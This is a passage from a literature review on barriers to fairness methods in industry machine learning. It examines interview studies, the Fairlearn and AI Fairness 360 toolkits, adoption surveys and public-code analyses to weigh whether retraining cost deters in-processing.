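*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. It reviews 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025, of which 106 included interviews and 28 included surveys. The studies cover fairness and other topics such as privacy, safety and the explanation of AI decisions.

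More than 120 of the studies in the review report a lack of expertise and training, and a similar number report a lack of organisational support. More than 100 report that guidelines and tools are too general for the product or stage of development at hand. Deng and colleagues do not describe computing costs or retraining as barriers.

Participants in interviews and surveys describe shortages of staff, time and money. Product teams often set the schedule and leave too little time to assess fairness properly. In interviews by Lancaster and colleagues in 2024 and by Smith and colleagues in 2025, participants said unreasonable deadlines had restricted them to superficial checks. Managers also resisted fairness work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had the greatest difficulty, since many were struggling to survive and had no dedicated fairness staff.

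The shortages described in the review are mostly of people, though long training runs could make them worse. Companies assigned software engineers and data scientists to the main product, which left few to test for unfairness. An engineer has to write, test and maintain a fairness penalty even if training takes only a minute.

Before 2023, many practitioners had never tested a product for fairness, and those who had usually acted on their own initiative or after a public complaint. More recent studies describe regular testing procedures and specialised jobs at some companies. If the early obstacles continue to weaken, more teams will have to choose a remedy, and computing costs could then matter more than they do in the existing interviews.

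A review this broad could miss a complaint that only a few users of one family of methods would make. It is also not fully independent of the earlier evidence, because three of its authors, including Kenneth Holstein, worked on the 2019 study, and every member of the team had published research that met its inclusion criteria.

### Why silence about retraining is ambiguous

None of these sources reports practitioners saying that the cost of retraining kept them from using a fairness method. If that cost were the main obstacle for most teams, interviewers who asked open questions about difficulties should have heard about it. The lack of such reports is weaker evidence about the few teams that have the data, authority and skills to use in-processing, because teams without them never reach the stage where they would have to pay for training.

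Boufaied and colleagues describe no clear case of in-processing among their 26 interviewees, so their study could hardly have detected teams giving up on it because of computing costs. Holstein and colleagues had about 56 respondents whose teams had tried to fix something, but their paper doesn't give the number who had changed the training objective. That number matters because a small sample can miss even a common problem. If computing costs made half of all teams that try in-processing give up, researchers who studied two people who had tried it would still have a 25% chance of hearing no complaint about the cost. With ten people, the chance would be only 0.1%.

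A team could also reject in-processing in advance because it expects a large computing bill. It could mention that concern without having tried the method, so the lack of such comments is stronger evidence here that cost was not the obstacle. However, many practitioners may not have known enough about in-processing to have an opinion on its cost, especially in 2019, when researchers were still developing the first fairness toolkits. Engineers who retrain models every week may also see the wait as a normal part of the job and not think to mention it.

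Interviews and surveys provide the least evidence about the models that are most expensive to train. Deng and colleagues found that most studies up to August 2025 dealt with conventional predictive systems. An engineer who works on a loan model that trains in four seconds, for example, can't tell an interviewer much about retraining a large language model. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

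Interviews are also better for discovering reasons than for counting them. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), which is based on interviews with technical leads on very large recommender systems, claims only that the challenges it reports exist and does not estimate how common they are. A survey could test the retraining claim more directly by asking teams that have group labels and control over their training code whether they had considered in-processing and, if they decided against it, why.

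## Studies of fairness toolkits and their users

Few of the people who spoke to researchers about their work on fairness in machine learning had clearly tried in-processing. Users of fairness toolkits are more likely to have come across it, because the two best-known toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, offer in-processing methods alongside simpler ones. Researchers have studied these users through interviews, observation, surveys and searches of public code.

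### What the two toolkits contain

Both toolkits are free Python libraries. IBM developed AI Fairness 360. Fairlearn began at Microsoft, and a community of contributors now maintains it. Their main methods are:

| Stage | Fairlearn | AI Fairness 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring unfairness | Metrics for each group | A larger set of metrics for data and models |
| Pre-processing | Removing correlation between the features and the sensitive attribute | Reweighting records, repairing features, learning new features |
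| In-processing | The reductions method (full and grid search), adversarial training | Both forms of reductions, adversarial debiasing, a penalised logistic regression, the method of Kearns and colleagues |
| Post-processing | Group thresholds | Two corrections for error rates, and changing decisions near the cut-off |

Suppose a lender uses Fairlearn's reductions method with gradient boosting. The engineer gives the library an ordinary learner, a constraint such as demographic parity, and a column with each past borrower's group. Any part of the fairness setting can then change with a small edit:

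- For a new fairness definition, the engineer replaces the constraint, for instance with equalized odds.
- For a new sensitive attribute, the engineer supplies a different column, or several columns, which Fairlearn combines into intersecting groups.
- For a new trade-off level, the engineer changes the permitted gap, which is a setting of the constraint.

The edit takes a minute, but the whole training procedure then has to run again, which can require 100 ordinary fits at the default limit. Those 100 fits take a little over three minutes if each takes two seconds, and about four days if each takes an hour.

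The trade-off level is the easiest of the three to get wrong. The algorithm has its own setting, eps, which looks like it sets the permitted gap but only limits how large the multipliers can grow. A user who varies only eps may see little change in the gap. This may be why Kenfack and colleagues found almost the same gap at tolerances of 0.01 and 0.9.

Two of Fairlearn's options reduce retraining. Grid search keeps every candidate model it trains, so a lender that later wants a different trade-off between fairness and accuracy can pick another candidate. The adversarial method can start from the weights of the previous run.

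AI Fairness 360 ties the fairness definition more closely to the method. Its adversarial debiasing method has a weight for the trade-off level, but its fairness definition is fixed as equalized odds. A lender that wants demographic parity instead has to edit the library's code or switch to another method, which may also require another type of model. To change the protected attribute, an engineer has to redefine the privileged and unprivileged groups and sometimes rebuild the dataset object that the library uses. Some changes of setting in this toolkit therefore take engineering time as well as computing time.

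Fairlearn's reductions method retrains the model. Setting group thresholds in Fairlearn takes about as much code and works on a model that is already trained.

### Whether toolkits suit commercial work

Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh carried out one of the first studies of what fairness toolkits lack. In a talk about the study, *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee (2021) asked whether the toolkits were fit for purpose in commercial settings, which few people had examined. The two held a focus group, compared six toolkits, interviewed practitioners who had dealt with fairness problems, and ran a survey to check the results with more people.

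A summary of the study by Thirunahari, in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, sorts the toolkits' gaps into three groups. First, the toolkits were hard to learn and gave little guidance on choosing a metric. Their results were either overwhelming or too simple, and non-technical colleagues could not read them without a "translation". Second, the toolkits covered only part of the model-building process and offered little information about possible remedies. Third, they were hard to adapt to a particular use and to fit into an existing pipeline.

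Thirunahari's list does not include running time, although a summary can easily omit a minor complaint. The list's entry on remedies is still relevant to in-processing, because a user who gets little information about the available remedies may never consider how long one takes to train.

In *Towards Fairness in Practice*, Richardson and colleagues (2021) set out to develop a rubric for judging whether fairness toolkits meet practitioners' needs. They had 20 practitioners use toolkits to make critical decisions in a simulated scenario.

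Compatibility with common coding frameworks was a frequent request in the first toolkit studies. *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) also lists requests for support for various types of model, a range of fairness metrics, guidance through the whole process and a gentler learning curve. Support for various models matters most for in-processing, because adversarial training and the reductions method each work only with certain kinds of model.

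### Watching practitioners at work

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) asked industry practitioners to think aloud while they learned and used a fairness toolkit, because people don't always describe their own habits accurately. Eleven people completed the sessions. The researchers then ran an anonymous survey, in which 56 people finished at least one section.

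Ten of the 11 participants said a toolkit had to integrate easily with their existing pipelines. Most copied example code from the toolkit and adapted it, so the example may determine which fairness definition and trade-off level a newcomer tries first.

Seven participants had framed their problem as regression (predicting a number), and five of them recast it as classification because the tools suited classification better. For example, a lender might predict only whether a borrower will repay at least half of a loan, instead of how much the borrower will repay. The model would then treat someone who repays 51% like someone who repays everything. These five participants were willing to do extra work and change their question to use a toolkit, so the tools' limits had shaped the project before training time could matter.

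The finding closest to computing cost comes from the survey, where 14 of 24 respondents said they would take the fastest available solution. If the 24 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 76%. "Fastest" could mean the shortest running time or the least time to get something in place. The second reading seems more likely, because Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues report neither computing cost nor retraining as an obstacle. Under either reading, a method that needs several runs to find a suitable penalty weight would be at a disadvantage.

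Balayn and colleagues gave tasks to 30 practitioners, of whom 11 already knew Fairlearn, nine knew AI Fairness 360 and ten had no practical experience of algorithmic fairness. The first task was to investigate whether a model could predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The ten newcomers then received a tutorial on one of the toolkits and a second task, about the use of medical services.

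Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not think about fairness between groups unprompted. Afterwards they compared fairness metrics, weighed them against accuracy and began to consider remedies. Lack of awareness was the first barrier for people like them, and an hour with a toolkit partly removed it.

But 12 of the 30, including six of the ten newcomers, used the toolkit uncritically. They calculated every available metric without asking what each one meant, and accepted a model once some of the numbers looked good. A team that works this way never chose a fairness definition, so it has little reason to retrain for a new one.

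Participants also said that their choice of toolkit depends on compatibility with existing code, regular maintenance, the learning curve, documentation, the number of functions and how well the toolkit adapts to different uses. Running time is not on this list, but that is only weak evidence that it doesn't affect their choice, because the paper leaves further detail on these factors to a supplement. The reasons participants gave are also less reliable than they seem, since some chose Fairlearn and others AI Fairness 360 for compatibility, often without knowing the other toolkit.

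Post-processing takes less computation than retraining, but one participant objected to methods that flip some of a model's predictions after it has made them. The participant thought a company could not admit to this in public, and asked, "How would society react to it?" A team with the same worry might prefer in-processing even if it took much longer.

### What goes with adoption in a survey of 181 people

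Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, tested statistically which attitudes are associated with using fairness toolkits. They adapted a standard questionnaire on why people adopt new technology and collected 181 responses in September 2024 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research.

The model first relates several attitudes to the intention to use a toolkit, and then relates intention, habit and support to how often people use one. The coefficients are standardised, so a coefficient of 0.465 for an attitude means that people who score one standard deviation higher on it score, on average, 0.465 standard deviations higher on intention, if their other attitudes are equal.

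| Factor | Link with intention to use | Link with actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | 0.465 | Not tested directly |
| Habit | 0.323 | 0.543 |
| Organisational and technical support | 0.090 (not significant) | 0.091 (not significant) |
| Ease of use | 0.056 (not significant) | Not tested directly |
| Opinions of colleagues and others | 0.011 (not significant) | Not tested directly |
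| Enjoyment | −0.067 (not significant) | Not tested directly |
| Intention to use | | 0.161 |

Expected performance had the strongest link with intention, and habit had the strongest link with actual use. The figure of 0.543 for habit is probably a misprint, since the published test statistic and standard deviation imply about 0.45, but habit would still come first. Together, the factors account for 63% of the variation in intention and 41% in use.

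The result for habit provides little evidence about causes, because people who use a toolkit often will agree that using it has become a habit. The result for expected performance is more informative, because it suggests that practitioners want evidence that a toolkit will help them. If they doubt that a method works, a shorter training time will not persuade them to try it. Expected performance has only a small indirect link with use, of about 0.075 (0.465 × 0.161), because intention is only weakly related to use.

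These results can't show whether computing cost discourages anyone. The original questionnaire has a factor for price, which compares a technology's benefits with its monetary cost, but Voria and colleagues left it out of the model because fairness toolkits are mostly free. Running a free library can still lead to a large computing bill, and no other factor measures that directly. The factor for support may have captured some of it, since it covers whether people have the resources and infrastructure they need. Its links with intention and use were small and not significant.

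The weak result for ease of use can be reconciled with the sessions in which ten of 11 people required easy integration. Voria and colleagues favoured respondents who already knew fairness toolkits well and so had got past the difficulties that stop a beginner. Expected performance and ease of use overlapped somewhat in the data, so their effects are hard to separate. The respondents also did many kinds of work. Only 14% were data analysts, data engineers or data scientists, and 15% were project managers, who may never have to fit a toolkit into a pipeline.

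### What happens to the tools themselves

A team that adopts a fairness toolkit depends on someone to keep it working as other software changes. In *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) studied how well developers maintain fairness tools on GitHub. They classified 32.2% of the projects as active, 62.7% as inactive and 5.1% as archived, meaning the owner has closed the project to changes. According to the abstract, 53% of the projects became inactive within their first three years.

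The paper variously gives the number of tools it covers as 50, 61 and 62, but its percentages fit 19, 37 and three tools out of 59. On any of these counts, most of the tools were no longer being developed.

The two main toolkits are among the more active projects. AI Fairness 360 had 838 forks, which are copies made to build on a project, and Fairlearn had 418. Industry projects generally attracted more activity than academic ones, which matters for in-processing because many of its methods come from academic papers. If a lender builds a method from an abandoned library into its training code, its own engineers will have to maintain it. Interest has also moved towards language models. Activity on LangTest, a tool for testing them, surged in 2023 and 2024.

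Mim and colleagues measured use only indirectly, through stars, watches, forks and proposed changes to the code on GitHub. These measures can include people who star a project but never run it, and miss organizations that run it regularly without interacting with it on GitHub.

### Measuring bias without correcting it

In *Fairness Set and Forgotten* (2025), Cannavale, Voria and colleagues used a more direct method and looked for toolkit functions in other people's programs. They found 1,096 public repositories (project folders) that appeared to import one of seven toolkits, and sorted them by hand. Nearly half held teaching material or code to reproduce a research paper. Only 31 applied machine learning to a practical task, and 20 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and projects that did not actually use a toolkit.

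Even some of these 20 look like coursework. One has "Fall2024-G9" in its name, and several deal with air quality or share prices, where it is not obvious which groups of people the model could treat unfairly.

The 20 projects called toolkit functions 106 times in the latest versions of their code:

| Purpose | Calls |
|---|---|
| Measuring or displaying bias | 99 |
| Post-processing | 4 |
| In-processing | 3 |
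| Pre-processing | 0 |

This comes closest to testing whether people avoid in-processing because of retraining. If retraining were their only objection, post-processing should be far more common than in-processing, but the two were almost equally rare. Seven calls are too few for a firm conclusion, and group thresholds have their own drawback because they require each applicant's group. But the gap between 99 and seven is much larger than the gap between four and three, which suggests that something discourages correction in general.

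Corrections also appeared one to two years after the corresponding metrics, in only four projects, and the median correction stayed in the code for 140 days, compared with about 620 days for metrics. Cannavale and colleagues interpret this as experimental use. Their suggested explanations for the low uptake include a lack of awareness, difficulty of use, poor integration, "perceived overhead" and the risk of making a model less accurate. They did not measure any of these, and "overhead" could equally mean engineers' time or computing time.

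Developers give few reasons for their changes in commit messages. Of the messages for 128 changes involving fairness functions, fewer than 5% mentioned a correction. One message described a change to the experiments "to run only a subset of fairness models". That developer may have been short of computing time or dropped the models that did not work.

Such searches miss some uses. The researchers' program did not detect functions that a developer had renamed, and a team that writes its own fairness penalty doesn't need a toolkit. Large companies, which train the most expensive models, keep most of their code private.

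### Ranking the obstacles

The table counts how many of these seven studies report each obstacle, whether practitioners mentioned it or researchers observed it. It leaves out explanations that researchers only suggested.

| Obstacle | Studies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit with existing code, models or pipelines | Lee and Singh; Richardson and colleagues; Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues; Balayn and colleagues | 4 |
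| Difficulty of learning and using the toolkit | The same four | 4 |
| Poor fit with the task | Lee and Singh; Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues; Balayn and colleagues | 3 |
| Lack of maintenance | Balayn and colleagues; Mim and colleagues | 2 |
| Too little time or support from the employer | Balayn and colleagues | 1 |
| Computing cost or retraining | None | 0 |

Integration and difficulty of use each appear in four studies, but integration should rank higher because ten of the 11 people whom Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues observed insisted on it, and the survey by Voria and colleagues found no significant link between ease of use and adoption. The survey also found no significant link between organisational support and adoption.

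Computing and retraining come last. The ranking records how often a problem came up, however, and says nothing about how many projects it stopped.

The studies are also less independent than their number suggests, because some share authors. Lee and Singh helped write the 2022 study, as did Kenneth Holstein, who led the 2019 interviews with product teams. Researchers who expect problems with integration may ask about them more carefully. Later papers also repeat the finding. *Aequitas Flow* (2024), which presents a newer toolkit, lists gaps in implementation, user experience and integration among the reasons for low adoption, but it cites Lee and Singh for this and adds no new evidence.

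Most of the samples were small, and the participants had an interest in the subject. Balayn and colleagues recruited partly through the toolkits' own discussion channels, and their participants were unpaid and typically took part to learn more about algorithmic harms. This recruitment was unlikely to reach people who had looked at a toolkit and rejected it.

Participants did not face some of the work and computing time that fairness methods can require in practice. Balayn and colleagues supplied small, preloaded tables of patient data and ready-to-run code. Nobody had to obtain group labels, the obstacle that product teams describe most often in interviews. Training was also quick. If a simple model fits in a tenth of a second, even 100 fits for the reductions method take only ten seconds.

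Sessions of one or two hours were practical only with models that trained quickly. If a participant's model had taken two weeks to train, the session would have ended before the first result. The studies with the closest observation of participants were therefore the least likely to show anyone giving up because of the wait.
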